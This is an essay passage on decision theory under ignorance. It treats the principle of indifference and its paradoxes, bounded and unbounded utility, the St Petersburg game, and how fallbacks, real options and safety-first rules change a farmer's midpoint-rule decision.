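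Jaynes treated Bertrand's puzzle in the same way, by imagining long straws falling on a circle on the floor. The puzzle does not specify the circle's size or position, so the answer should not depend on either. This eliminates two of the answers, because an even spread of points over one circle's circumference cannot also hold for a smaller circle inside it, and an even spread of midpoints over one circle's area cannot also hold for a circle slightly to the side. Only an even spread over the distance from the centre works for every circle, and it gives 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague then tossed broom straws at a five-inch circle, and the chord lengths from 128 successful tosses closely matched the predicted distribution.

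The experiment supports the prediction for straws that someone throws without much skill. Drory (2015) objects that the symmetries do not single out one answer to the original puzzle, because they take a different mathematical form for each way of selecting chords. Picking two points on the circumference and joining them, for example, is a different way of selecting a chord from throwing a straw. Drory argues that Jaynes's method can yield each of the three classical answers, depending on the selection procedure.

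Jaynes's approach does better with the cubes, up to a point. If the unit of length is irrelevant, the probability of an interval should depend only on the ratio between its ends, so that 1 to 2 cm is as likely as 2 to 4 cm. Van Fraassen calculates that if a cube's edge is between 1 and 3 cm, the probability that it is below 2 cm is then 0.63. The area of a face is correspondingly between 1 and 9 cm², and the probability that it is below 4 cm² is also 0.63.

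If the farmer's harvest will be between 1 and 100 sacks, this method gives an average utility of 3.91, whether we start from the harvest or from its square root, so the farmer should keep the grain. But the result depends heavily on the lowest possible harvest. If that is a hundredth of a sack instead of one sack, the average falls to 2.15. If it is zero, the method gives no probabilities, so a farmer who might harvest nothing cannot use it.

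Van Fraassen's decisive counterexample is a puzzle by Richard von Mises. A glass holds 10 cc of wine and water, with at least 1 cc of each, and we want the probability that at least half of the mixture is water. Following the philosopher Peter Milne, van Fraassen gets 0.27 when he applies the method of ratios to water's share of the glass, but 0.5 when he applies it to the amount of wine per unit of water. Jaynes had already conceded that he did not know how to solve the puzzle, and he suspected that it leaves too much unspecified for any answer to respect all the resulting symmetries.

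### Is the evidence really symmetrical?

The philosopher Roger White defended the principle in 2010 against puzzles like the cube factory. He argued that the judgements about which claims the evidence supports equally contradict one another before anyone assigns a probability, so the principle is not the source of the contradictions.

For the cubes, the argument runs as follows:

1. The evidence supports "the edge is at most 1 cm" and "the edge is more than 1 cm" equally.
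2. It also supports "the volume is between 0 and 1 cm³" and "the volume is between 1 and 2 cm³" equally.
3. An edge of at most 1 cm is the same thing as a volume of at most 1 cm³, and an edge of more than 1 cm is the same thing as a volume between 1 and 8 cm³.
4. So the evidence supports a volume between 1 and 2 cm³ exactly as much as it supports a volume between 1 and 8 cm³.

The conclusion is absurd, because nothing rules out volumes between 2 and 8 cm³. At least one of the first two judgements must therefore be false. The argument did not use the principle of indifference as a premise.

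This argument assumes that equal support is transitive. If two claims have exactly equal support, a slight change to one of them should make their support unequal. Suppose we move the boundary from 1 cm to 1.01 cm. If the evidence supported the two original claims equally, it should now favour the claim that the edge is below the boundary. But someone who knows nothing about the factory is no better able to compare the new claims than the old ones. Their evidence gives them no way to compare the claims, which is different from supporting them equally. Being unable to compare claims is not a transitive relation, so step 4 no longer follows, and it gives no reason to assign equal probabilities.

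*Impermissive Bayesianism* likewise concludes that White's defence fails. Even if it succeeded, it would not help the farmer much, because it would show that the farmer's judgements about sacks and about utilities cannot both be right, but not which one to drop. The defence works best for people who, like Greaves, use the principle only where the symmetry is plain.

### Avoiding the worst inaccuracy

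In *Accuracy, Risk, and the Principle of Indifference*, Pettigrew argues for equal probabilities from the aim of having accurate beliefs. We can measure the inaccuracy of a set of probabilities by comparing each one with the truth, which is 1 for the possibility that comes true and 0 for the others, and adding up the squares of the differences. With two possibilities, someone who assigns them 0.7 and 0.3 has an inaccuracy of 0.18 if the first comes true and 0.98 if the second does. Someone who assigns 0.5 to each has an inaccuracy of 0.5 either way. Equal probabilities have the smallest possible worst-case inaccuracy for any number of possibilities, so Pettigrew proposes that an agent without evidence should adopt them.

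The calculation is correct, but it assumes a list of possibilities. For the cubes, suppose the list is "edge at most 1 cm" and "edge more than 1 cm". Probabilities of one half each have a worst-case inaccuracy of 0.5, while probabilities of 1/8 and 7/8 have one of 1.53. If the list instead divides the volumes into eight equal intervals, assigning 1/8 to each has a worst case of 0.875, while assigning one half to the interval with the smallest volumes and sharing the rest equally has a worst case of 1.14. The even spread has the lower worst case on each list, so the argument cannot settle which list to use.

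A second difficulty is the attitude to risk. *Laws of Credence and Laws of Choice* (2017) points out that Pettigrew's argument relies on maximin, the rule that ranks options by their worst results. A farmer who used maximin to choose between acts would keep the grain whenever sowing might end in ruin, without averaging the outcomes. Someone who defends the midpoint rule with Pettigrew's argument has to explain why the farmer should consider only the worst case when forming beliefs, but give the best and worst cases equal weight when acting on them. In *Justifying the principle of indifference*, Williamson (2018) offers and prefers a practical version of the argument, in which the agent minimises worst-case expected loss instead of inaccuracy, but this version still needs a reason for concentrating on the worst case.

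In *Learning is a Risky Business*, the philosopher Wayne Myrvold (2017) objects that Pettigrew's equal probabilities make it impossible to learn from experience. Suppose the farmer plants ten seeds, each of which may or may not sprout. An agent without evidence might treat all 1,024 possible sequences of results as equally likely. If the first nine seeds sprout, two sequences remain, one in which the tenth sprouts and one in which it doesn't. These are still equally likely, so the farmer gives the tenth seed a chance of one half, the same as before any seed sprouted. A farmer who instead began by treating every possible rate of sprouting as equally likely would now give the tenth seed a chance of 10/11.

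In the later *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, Pettigrew (2022) accepts part of this criticism and holds that a rational agent may begin with equal probabilities but does not have to. That is enough to defend the farmer who uses the midpoint rule against a charge of irrationality, but not to criticise a neighbour who doesn't.

Other philosophers have tried to derive indifference from the Principal Principle, according to which an agent who knows an event's objective chance should assign the event that probability. Wroński, Gyenis and Cocchiaro (2025) argue that the derivation fails.

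### Is utility a privileged scale?

Even if no general argument identifies the right partition, there might still be reason to partition by utility when making decisions. One reason is that an agent who cannot describe the outcomes may have no other scale to use. If the farmer doesn't know whether the plant yields grain, fibre or poison, the farmer can't measure the harvest in sacks, so no second scale conflicts with utility.

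Another reason is that the zero and unit of a utility scale are conventional. Van Fraassen explains that if shifting an interval along a scale must not change its measure, then intervals of equal length must get equal weight. Shifting is inappropriate for harvests because they have a natural zero, an empty field, and cannot be negative. Utility has no natural zero, so this symmetry under shifts seems to favour an even spread over utility in particular.

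The mistake in this argument is to treat relabelling outcomes as moving from one outcome to another. The farmer may call ruin 0 instead of −10, but that doesn't show that a result between −10 and −9 on the original scale is as likely as one between 0 and 1, because these are different results whatever we call them. A farmer who considers results near ruin twice as likely as results near plenty can relabel the scale without changing that belief. The scale is symmetric because of how we measure preferences, so its symmetry is no evidence about how the plants will do.

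An even spread over utility also makes beliefs about the world depend on tastes. With a utility of √w, harvests of less than one sack have utilities from 0 to 1, and harvests of more than 81 sacks have utilities from 9 to 10, so the farmer must give each range a probability of 10%. A neighbour with the same evidence who values every sack equally would give them 1% and 19%, and the two would disagree about the likely harvest only because they value extra sacks differently.

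A single farmer can face the same conflict. Suppose the farmer must also decide whether to build a larger barn, whose value is proportional to the harvest. Spreading probability evenly over the barn's utility gives a 64% chance of a harvest of more than 36 sacks, compared with 40% in the decision about sowing. The farmer would have two different beliefs about the same harvest and could lose money by betting on both.

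Utility is therefore a reasonable scale to use when no other is available. A farmer who can't describe the outcomes can use the midpoint without contradicting any other belief. Once the farmer can describe the outcomes in sacks, the farmer should form a belief about sacks first and derive the utilities from it. The midpoint could still be the right average, but the farmer would need a reason to think so.

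### When several partitions are equally good

Sometimes closer analysis shows that one partition is better than another. The mathematician d'Alembert considered the chance of at least one head in two tosses of a coin. Since a head on the first toss makes the second unnecessary, he distinguished three cases: heads, tails then heads, and tails twice. He treated these as equally likely and concluded that the chance was 2/3, but it is 3/4. Sinn (1980), in *A Rehabilitation of the Principle of Insufficient Reason*, comments that d'Alembert would have been right to treat the cases equally if he really had no reason to think one more plausible. But a diagram of the two tosses would have shown him that the first case is as likely as the other two together.

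Sinn also proposes a method for cases where no such reason turns up. He takes an example from Savage, in which an urn contains two white balls, two black balls or one of each, and someone draws both balls. If we treat these three possibilities as equally likely, the chance of one ball of each colour is 1/3. But we could also distinguish "white then black" from "black then white", which makes four possibilities and a chance of 1/2. Sinn suggests applying indifference to the two partitions as well, which makes the chance the average of 1/3 and 1/2, or 5/12.

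He justifies this with a more general form of Kreinovich's argument about mixing lotteries, which also covers partitions if the agent has no idea which of them is right. Ellsberg's bettors can again resist the argument by rejecting independence.

The average also depends on which partitions are on the list. For the farmer, the average of 5 and 6.67 is 5.83, so the grain, at 6, is slightly better. But suppose the plant spreads outward in a circle from the spot where the farmer sows it. The harvest is proportional to the circle's area, so the farmer's utility, its square root, is proportional to the radius. The total distance the farmer walks to carry the harvest to the centre is proportional to the cube of the radius. Spreading probability evenly over that distance gives an average utility of 7.5. Adding this third partition raises the overall average to 6.39, so the farmer should sow the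 seed.

The problem of duplicates then returns. An even spread over the radius is the same as an even spread over utility, but someone might list it as a separate candidate, which lowers the average to 6.04. If they also list the diameter, the average is 5.83 and the farmer should keep the grain after all. To prevent this, the farmer would need rules for when two partitions count as the same and for which partitions belong on the list.

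A more cautious method is to calculate the result under each defensible partition and see whether the verdict changes. For the farmer, the average value of sowing ranges from 5 to 7.5, so the choice of partition matters only if the grain is worth an amount in that range. Below it, sowing is better under every partition, and above it, keeping the grain is. Within the range, the farmer could decline to adopt a single set of probabilities. *Principles of Indifference* (Eva, 2019) describes similar attempts to escape the paradoxes with imprecise beliefs.

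The farmer could also look for a reason to prefer one quantity. If the plant grows outward for one season at an unknown but steady speed, the speed determines the radius, and the radius determines the harvest. An even spread over speeds is then more natural than an even spread over sacks. It gives an average harvest of 5, so a farmer whose grain is worth 6 should keep the grain. This farmer uses some botany to choose the quantity, and applies indifference only to the speeds.

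## Where the bounds on utility come from

A farmer who spreads belief evenly over speeds, sacks or utilities needs a lowest and a highest value. Under the midpoint rule these two values determine the decision, and so far the farmer's −10 and 10 have no justification. There are serious arguments that a rational agent's utilities must have limits, but they give almost no help in locating those limits.

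### Why the rule needs bounds

Suppose the farmer sets no upper limit on how good the new seed might be, and tries to treat every utility from 0 upwards as equally likely. The range contains infinitely many stretches one unit long, and an even spread must give each of them the same probability. If that probability is above 0, enough stretches together have a probability of more than 1. If it is 0, the probabilities of all the stretches add up to 0, but they must add up to 1 because the utility has to fall in one of them. So probability cannot be spread evenly over an infinite range.

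The last step assumes that probabilities add up over infinite collections, which some theorists don't require. Gaifman and Liu, in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, explain that Savage required probabilities to add up only over finite collections. An agent can then give every stretch a probability of 0 and the whole range a probability of 1. But this also gives every finite range a probability of 0, so the farmer must be certain that the seed is worth more than a trillion units, which is a strange thing to believe out of ignorance.

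We could instead start with finite bounds and let them grow. The trouble is that the average then depends on how they grow:

| Lower bound | Upper bound | Average | Average when n = 100 | Verdict at n = 100, with the grain at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −n | n | 0 | 0 | Keep the grain |
| −n | n + 6 | 3 | 3 | Sow the new seed |
| −n | 2n | n/2 | 50 | Sow the new seed |
| −2n | n | −n/2 | −50 | Keep the grain |

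As n increases, each of these ranges eventually includes any given number, so (L + U)/2 has no limit that we could use as the average of an unbounded range.

If only one bound is missing, the rule still determines a choice, but the same one for every act. With L fixed at −10, the farmer sows the seed for every U above 12. With U fixed at 10, the farmer keeps the grain for every L of −8 or below. An agent who can't rule out ever greater benefits will therefore try every act, and one who can't rule out ever greater disasters will try none.

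### The St Petersburg game

Missing bounds also cause trouble for an agent who knows all the probabilities. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 if it happens on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The expected winnings are

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which exceeds every finite sum. A player who maximises expected money should thus pay any price for one game, despite a 75% chance of winning no more than $4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* traces the problem to a letter that Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1713.

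The mathematician Gabriel Cramér replied in 1728 that a sensible person has no more use for twenty million coins than for ten million. If prizes above 2^m dollars are worth no more than 2^m, each of the first m results contributes 1 to the average and the later ones together contribute 1 more, so the game is worth m + 1. With a cap of 2^20, about a million dollars, the game is worth $21.

Cramér also suggested that the value of money might grow without limit, as the square root of the amount. His version of the game, which pays half as much, is then worth the same as about 2.9 coins for certain. But in 1934 Karl Menger showed how to restore the paradox by raising the prizes until the nth is worth 2^n units of utility. A bound on utility prevents this in a way that diminishing returns alone can't.

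The cap's exact position matters little here. Raising it about a thousandfold, to 2^30, increases the game's value only from 21 to 31, because the extra prizes are so improbable. An agent with probabilities can therefore be badly wrong about the upper bound and still choose well. The midpoint rule is much more sensitive, since any error in the upper bound shifts the midpoint by half as much. The midpoint between 2 and 2^20 is about 524,000, and raising the cap to 2^30 increases it to about 537 million.

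Without a bound, expected utility also stops distinguishing between options. A game that always pays one unit more than St Petersburg is obviously better, but both have an infinite expectation. The same problem affects ordinary decisions. If sowing the seed and keeping the grain each carry some tiny chance of leading to such a game, both have infinite expected utility, and the farmer can't use the theory to choose between them.

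*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) describes a more practical failure. Lin, who values every dollar equally, holds a ticket for a St Petersburg game. A stranger offers to swap it for a ticket to a separate game of the same kind and add $100. Lin spends $50 travelling to make the swap, but on arrival learns that the stranger's ticket has won $16. Her own ticket, still unplayed, is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she refuses the $116 and goes home. She would have refused the swap whatever the stranger's ticket had won, so she could have stayed at home and kept the $50.

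Russell and Isaacs don't conclude that utilities must be bounded. They blame inconsistency between an agent's preferences before and after it learns the answer to a question with infinitely many possible answers, and they argue that some agents with infinite utilities avoid this inconsistency. Their argument rules out Lin's kind of unboundedness but not other kinds.

### Do the axioms of rational choice require bounds?

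Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from postulates about preferences among acts. Gaifman and Liu explain that, given some background assumptions, his first six postulates cover acts with finitely many possible outcomes, and that he added a seventh to cover the rest. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, points out that standard axiom systems for expected utility, including Savage's, require utility to be bounded.

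An agent who satisfies the continuity condition and ranks every conceivable act must have bounded utility. If utility were unbounded, we could construct a ticket to a St Petersburg game with prizes in utility, and the agent would have to rank it. Continuity would then require some lottery between $1 and the ticket to be exactly as good as $2. But a lottery with any chance of the ticket, however small, is better than $2, and one with no chance of it is just $1, so no such lottery exists.

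The argument therefore needs acts with infinitely many possible outcomes. Gaifman and Liu think a realistic theory can do without them, since people choose among finitely many options with finitely many consequences. Fishburn (1975), in *Unbounded Expected Utility*, gives axioms that allow some infinite lotteries without requiring utility to be bounded, provided each lottery has finite expected utility. *Utility need not be bounded* also attributes the bound to the way the usual systems treat infinite games, and modifies Savage's postulates accordingly. An agent can thus reject the bound by leaving some mathematically definable gambles unranked.

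*Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (Christiano 2022) makes that escape look less attractive, with a proof that doesn't assume the agent has a utility function. Suppose there is an endless series of prizes, each so much better than the last that the agent prefers a coin toss between the next prize and nothing to having the current one for certain. A game gives nothing with probability 1/2, the first prize with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/8, and so on.

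Every result in the game can be replaced with a better one. Instead of nothing, the player gets a coin toss between nothing and the first prize. Instead of the first prize, the player gets a toss between nothing and the second, and so on through the series. Since every result is better, the game as a whole should be better. But the chance of winning nothing is now 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2, the chance of the first prize is half of 1/2, or 1/4, and the chance of the second is half of 1/4, or 1/8. These are the original probabilities, so the game would have to be better than itself.

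Things get worse if outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good. For example, a game might have utilities of 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. If we pair the results from the beginning, the first pair contributes 1/2 − 3/4 = −1/4, and every later pair is also negative, so the game seems worse than nothing. If we set the first result aside and pair the rest, we get 1/2, then −3/4 + 9/8 = 3/8, and every later pair is also positive, so the game seems better than nothing. The answer depends on the order in which we admit the good and bad outcomes, which is the same difficulty we face when we let L and U both grow.

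Commenters on Christiano's post objected that it takes for granted that an agent has preferences over infinite mixtures. Christiano replied that this was an explicit premise, and that our real uncertainty about quantities such as the number of happy people already resembles a St Petersburg game. Someone who allows only finitely many outcomes in each decision also has to explain what it means to say that the remaining outcomes matter without limit. I find no knockdown answer on either side in that exchange, but

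 both sides treat unboundedness as a claim about what the agent wants. As Christiano admits, someone who really does want ever more can't simply decide not to.

### The price of a bound

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows what an agent has to accept if its utilities are bounded. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%, so each seems well worth taking. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket gives 10^50,000 years with a probability of less than one in 10^21, and the person almost certainly dies that night.

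Any theory of how to value such tickets must have one of three unattractive features. On a reckless theory, any sure thing is worse than an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough prize. On a timid theory, there is a point past which no increase in the prize makup for a slight fall in probability. On a non-transitive theory, every swap is an improvement, but the last ticket is not better than the first. For an agent who maximises expected value, being timid is the same as having an upper bound on utility.

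Suppose that x years of happy life have a utility of x/(x + 1,000), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. The sixth swap gives a million years with a probability of 99.4%, for an expected utility of 0.9930. The seventh gives ten million years with a probability of 99.3%, but lowers the expected utility to 0.9929. The agent therefore accepts six swaps and refuses the seventh, giving up a 99.3% chance of nine million more years to avoid an extra one-in-a-thousand risk of getting nothing.

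Some consequences are harder to defend. Beckstead and Thomas imagine two coin tosses. The first yields 10^10 happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second yields 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. An agent for whom 10^10 happy years is already very close to the bound prefers the first toss, because the extra second of misery lowers expected utility more than the extra happy years raise it.

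Lower bounds have similar effects. In an example of Kosonen's, one gamble creates many unhappy lives if a coin lands heads and gives one person a lollipop if it lands tails. A second gamble creates far more unhappy lives on heads and gives two people lollipops on tails. If the unhappy lives in the first gamble already bring utility close to the lower bound, the agent may choose the second gamble for the extra lollipop. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of lower bounds, because each further year of a bad life doesn't seem to matter less than the one before.

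This is awkward for the midpoint rule, which needs both bounds. A defender who finds only the upper bound plausible ends up with an agent who never acts. Rejecting bounds altogether also has problems, since Beckstead and Thomas show that reckless theories run into St Petersburg troubles even if they don't use expected utility. Accepting bounds as the least bad option is reasonable, but the agent still has to find out where they are.

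### Preferences, convenience and imagination

If the bounds belong to the agent's preferences, we can look for them with lotteries. On the farmer's scale, an empty field is worth 0 and the grain is worth 1. Suppose the farmer would trade the grain for a 10% chance of lasting plenty, with an empty field otherwise, but would not trade it for a smaller chance of any prize, however good. The upper bound is then 10, because a 10% chance of a prize worth 10 is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1, the same as the grain.

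We can test the lower bound, L, by offering the farmer a choice between an empty field for certain and a gamble that brings in the grain unless a catastrophe occurs. If L is −10, the farmer takes the gamble whenever the chance of catastrophe is below 1/11, or about 9.1%, however terrible the catastrophe is. Most people would not run a 9% risk of killing the whole village to save one harvest. A farmer who feels the same way has a lower bound far below −10, or no lower bound at all.

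Bounds of this kind cover everything the agent could care about, so they are too wide for most decisions. The death of everyone on the island may be the worst outcome the farmer can rank, but it is a poor choice of L for a decision about where to put a fence. To set bounds for a particular act, the agent also needs to know what the act could do, for example whether the plant can survive outside the field.

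A second kind of bound is stipulated. Cramér's cap of ten or twenty million coins makes the sum finite, and the designer of an artificial agent may limit its rewards to a fixed range to keep training stable. Unlike relabelling a scale, cutting it short changes the agent's preferences, because the agent becomes indifferent between all the outcomes beyond the cut. If the farmer stops counting at the loss of the field, losing the village as well counts as no worse. A floor at the worst result the agent can endure needs a separate justification, since it reflects the agent's limits and not how bad outcomes can be.

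Often the agent sets the bounds at the best and worst outcomes that come to mind. The agent can at least describe these outcomes, but the range then depends on the agent's imagination. Suppose a farmer can think of no outcome worse than −6 and decides to sow. Then a neighbour tells a story about a plague of weeds, L drops to −10, and the farmer keeps the grain. If the story was fiction, the farmer has learned nothing about the seed. And if disasters are easier to picture than benefits, this method will make the agent cautious for a reason that has nothing to do with the act.

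What people can imagine also limits the lottery method. Gaifman and Liu criticise Savage's system for requiring an agent to evaluate impossible combinations, such as arriving by plane when the airline has cancelled the flight. Asking a farmer to compare one harvest with a 9% chance of the worst thing that could ever happen makes nearly the same demand. The farmer may answer, but it's doubtful that the preference existed before the question.

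### Not knowing how close the bound is

Even an agent with definite bounds on its utility may not know how close its utility is to them. Suppose an altruist wants many happy lives, wherever and whenever they occur, and cares less about each extra life as the total approaches a bound. The value of helping someone today then depends on how many happy lives there have already been. *How do bounded utility functions work if you are uncertain*, an online discussion, attributes to the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson an objection of this kind, that the altruist would have to study the welfare of the ancient Egyptians before deciding what to do now.

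Kosonen, building on a case from Beckstead and Thomas, shows how a bound on utility can distort a choice. Suppose the world's utility is 0.999 out of a possible 1 if humanity's past was excellent, which is 95% likely, and 0.5 if it was mediocre. One act would bring an enormous benefit, but only if the past was excellent. It can add at most 0.001 to utility, so its expected gain is at most 0.00095. Another act would bring a small benefit, adding 0.02, but only if the past was mediocre. Its expected gain is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. An agent who maximizes expected utility should therefore choose the small and unlikely benefit over the enormous and likely one.

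Participants in the online discussion reply that the past usually makes no difference. If many happy Egyptians reduce the value of what we could gain today, they also reduce the value of what we would have to give up, so the same option is still better. This is exactly right for some utility functions. If x is total welfare and utility is 1 − e^(−x/k), where k is a positive constant, adding a fixed amount of past welfare multiplies every later difference in utility by the same number. But only straight lines and exponential curves have this property, and neither has both an upper and a lower bound if welfare can be any positive or negative amount. The function above, for example, has no lower bound. The reply also fails in Kosonen's case, where the benefits depend on what the past was like.

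Someone in the discussion also proposed ignoring the past by subtracting the two options' utilities before averaging. With bounded utilities, this always gives the same answer as averaging first and then subtracting.

Under the midpoint rule, an agent acts if the status quo lies in the lower half of the range between the bounds. An altruist who can't tell whether the world is 20% or 80% of the way up can't apply the rule. Treating every position as equally likely would put the status quo at 50% on average, which is a tie, so the altruist would do nothing. The farmer is better placed to apply the rule, because the value of another year of grain depends on the farmer's own comparisons and not on the history of the world.

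### When the bounds are only roughly known

None of these sources usually supplies both bounds precisely enough. The axioms and impossibility proofs fix neither bound. Stipulated bounds are precise, but someone with a different convention would get a different verdict. The farmer's preferences are the best candidate, but they would have to be very precise. The verdict changes if L rises from −10 to just above −8, which raises the highest acceptable chance of catastrophe in the farmer's gamble only from 9.1% to just over 11.1%.

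There are exceptions. A contract may limit both a buyer's possible loss and possible gain, so the buyer can compare two familiar outcomes with the status quo. But someone who knows an act that well often also knows something about the probabilities, and so needs the rule less.

When the bounds are uncertain, the agent can calculate the average for every pair of bounds that seems defensible. Suppose the farmer thinks L lies between −12 and −6, and U between 8 and 14. The average then runs from (−12 + 8)/2 = −2 to (−6 + 14)/2 = 4. If the grain were worth 5, the farmer should keep it whatever the exact bounds, and if it were worth −3, the farmer should sow. If it were worth 1, the choice would depend on the exact bounds, so the rule doesn't settle the matter. Using only −10 and 10, near the middle of these ranges, would hide that dependence.

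It is often more useful to report the break-even bound, the value at which the verdict changes. For a given U, this is L = 2s − U. If the grain is worth 1, the bound is −6 when U is 8, −8 when U is 10, and −12 when U is 14. The farmer can then say that if lasting plenty is worth 10, the seed is worth sowing unless it could do worse than −8. A neighbour who disagrees about the worst case can see whether the disagreement changes the verdict.

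The farmer can find the break-even point without numbers by looking for a disaster such that a fair coin toss between it and lasting plenty is just as good as another year of grain. That disaster might be losing the use of the field for three years. The farmer then needs to find out whether the seed could do anything worse, and a visiting botanist might know.

However, the botanist has to say what is possible, not just what is likely. If the botanist says the plant could ruin the field for a decade but almost certainly won't, the midpoint rule still uses the ruined decade as its lower bound and gives it as much weight as the best outcome. A farmer who thinks that is too much weight knows something about the probabilities, and should use that knowledge instead of the even spread.

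## What a lowest endurable outcome does to the verdict

The lowest outcome an agent can endure, e, is often much better than the worst outcome that could happen. Suppose the village could get through a year worth −2 to the farmer, in which the field yields nothing and some stored food is lost, but could not get through anything worse. Then e is −2. The new seed might still bring anything from −10 to 10, and another year of grain is still worth 1.

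The farmer's decision depends on which of three roles e = −2 plays. It could be the value of an exit, if the farmer can dig up the plant when it starts to go wrong and end the year at −2. It could be the bottom of the scale, if nothing worse than −2 can happen. Or it could be the threshold for a veto, if the farmer refuses any act that might end below −2.

### Three calculations with the same number

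Let X be the utility of sowing without an exit, spread evenly from L to U. With an exit worth e, the farmer gets whichever is larger, X or e, which we write as max(X, e). The chance that X falls below e is (e − L)/(U − L), and the farmer then gets e. Otherwise X lies between e and U, where its average is (e + U)/2. The expected utility is therefore

E[max(X, e)] = e × (e − L)/(U − L) + (e + U)/2 × (U − e)/(U − L) = (U² + e² − 2Le)/(2(U − L)).

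For the farmer, the formula gives 0.4 × (−2) + 0.6 × 4 = 1.6, which is higher than 1, so the farmer should sow. The formula also equals the midpoint plus (e − L)²/(2(U − L)), so an exit can only raise the average. Any exit worth more than about −3.7 would change the farmer's decision.

If −2 is the bottom of the scale, it replaces −10 as L, and the average is (−2 + 10)/2 = 4. This is higher than 1.6 because an exit leaves a 40% chance of ending at −2, while a new lower bound spreads that 40% over the range from −2 to 10. The farmer may use 4 only after learning that nothing worse than −2 can happen. A farmer who has merely stopped caring how much worse than −2 things get should use 1.6, because the bad results are as likely as before and each now counts as −2.

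A veto depends on the chance of falling below −2, which is 8/20, or 40%. A farmer who tolerates no such chance keeps the grain.

| e | Average with an exit worth e | Average with e as the lower bound | Chance of falling below e |
|---|---|---|---|
| −9 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 5% |
| −6 | 0.4 | 2 | 20% |
| −2 | 1.6 | 4 | 40% |
| 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 50% |

Raising e makes sowing look better in the second and third columns and worse in the last, because a higher e means a more comfortable fallback for an agent with an exit, but means that an agent with a veto can bear less. Someone who reports only that "the floor is −2" leaves out the deciding fact, which is whether the agent has an exit or a veto.

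### Exits in business and on the farm

Economists study exits as "real options", the choices a manager can still make after a project has begun. Trigeorgis, in *Real Options*, describes an oil company with a one-year lease on undeveloped land. If the oil price falls for good, the company can abandon the project and sell its equipment. If carrying on is worth V and the equipment would sell for A, the project is worth V + max(A − V, 0) to the company, which equals max(V, A). Abandonment therefore works just like the farmer's exit.

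In one of his examples, a project costs $104 million and will be worth $180 million in a year if the oil price rises, or $60 million if it falls, with equal chances. The average is $120 million, which is worth $100 million today at his discount rate of 20%. That is less than the project costs, so the company should turn it down. Now suppose the company could sell everything for $90 million if the oil price falls, a figure invented here for illustration. The average becomes $135 million, worth $112.5 million today, and the project is worth doing.

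An exit can also make a marginal project safer. NYU Stern's *Valuing an Option to Abandon* uses a hypothetical example in which Disney joins a property developer in a venture whose expected cash flows are worth $254 million, only $4 million more than it costs. If Disney can sell its share back for $150 million at any time in the next five years, it can limit its loss to about $100 million, ignoring interest, even if the properties become worthless.

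Exits often have to be prepared in advance. Trigeorgis notes that general-purpose equipment sells for more than specialised equipment, and that a company can invest in stages so that it can stop after each one. Similarly, the farmer could sow one corner of the field first.

Waiting is also an option, and acting can destroy it. An oil company that drills early gives up the chance to see where the price goes, so Trigeorgis argues that it should start early only if the project is worth substantially more than it costs. Suppose a botanist will visit the island next year and tell the farmer exactly how the seed would do. A farmer who stores the seed until then will get whichever is larger, X or the grain's 1. By the formula above, with 1 in place of e, this is worth (100 + 1 + 20)/40 = 3.025 on average, leaving aside the year's delay, compared with 1.6 for sowing now with an exit. An agent who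 counts the exits from acting should therefore also count the options that acting would destroy.

### When the exit fails

The figure of 1.6 assumes that the farmer always notices trouble in time. If the exit works with the same probability q however bad the result would have been, the exit adds 1.6q to the midpoint of 0. The farmer should then sow only if q is above 62.5%.

In practice, exits tend to fail in the worst cases. Suppose any result below −6 means the plant has spread beyond the field and digging it up no longer helps. The exit then covers only results between −6 and −2, and the average with the exit is 0.4, so the farmer should keep the grain. The exit still works in half of the cases where the farmer would want it, but it provides only a quarter of the original benefit because it fails where it would have saved the most.

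This is why discussions of precaution give special attention to irreversible harm. The Rio Declaration of 1992, a United Nations statement on the environment, applies its precautionary approach to "threats of serious or irreversible damage". An agent with an even spread of belief needs no separate principle for irreversibility and should account for it by using X instead of max(X, e) in the calculation.

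An exit may also protect only the person who leaves. If the farmer can sail away when the plant chokes the island, the farmer ends at −2 and the neighbours are left with the plant. Sowing is then worth 1.6 to a farmer who cares only about their own prospects. But if the −10 stood for the ruin of the village, and the farmer cares about the village as much as ever, sailing away makes nothing better and sowing is still worth 0. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reports a related complaint by the philosopher Simon Caney that the people who take the risk of catastrophic warming would get almost all the benefits, while the harm would fall especially on poor countries.

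### Safety first

Without an exit, an agent may prefer to rule out dangerous acts from the start. The economist Maurice Allais thought prudent people do this. Clark quotes him in *Allais Paradox* as saying that they begin by "fixing a maximum loss" that they do not want to exceed in any case. Allais saw nothing irrational in preferring a near-certain £2 million to a tiny chance of a vast prize, even when the gamble has a far higher expected value.

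In 1952, the economist A. D. Roy proposed a less absolute rule for investors, called "safety first". The investor chooses a disaster level and picks the portfolio with the lowest chance of falling below it. Chiu, Wong and Li (2012) explain in *Roy’s Safety‐First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events* that Roy also required the expected final wealth to be at least as high as the disaster level. They find that without this condition, the rule can lead investors to borrow heavily in pursuit of a target.

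Roy's investor doesn't need to know the full probability distribution. If a portfolio has mean m and standard deviation σ, and m is above the disaster level e, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that the chance of ending at e or below is at most σ²/(m − e)². The investor can therefore minimize this limit by picking the portfolio with the highest (m − e)/σ. Suppose a cautious portfolio has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and a bold one has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 6. With e at 0, the ratios are 2.5 and 1.33, so the investor picks the cautious portfolio, which has at most a 16% chance of disaster. With e at 4, the ratios are 0.5 and 0.67, so the investor picks the bold one, even though both limits are then above 100% and therefore uninformative.

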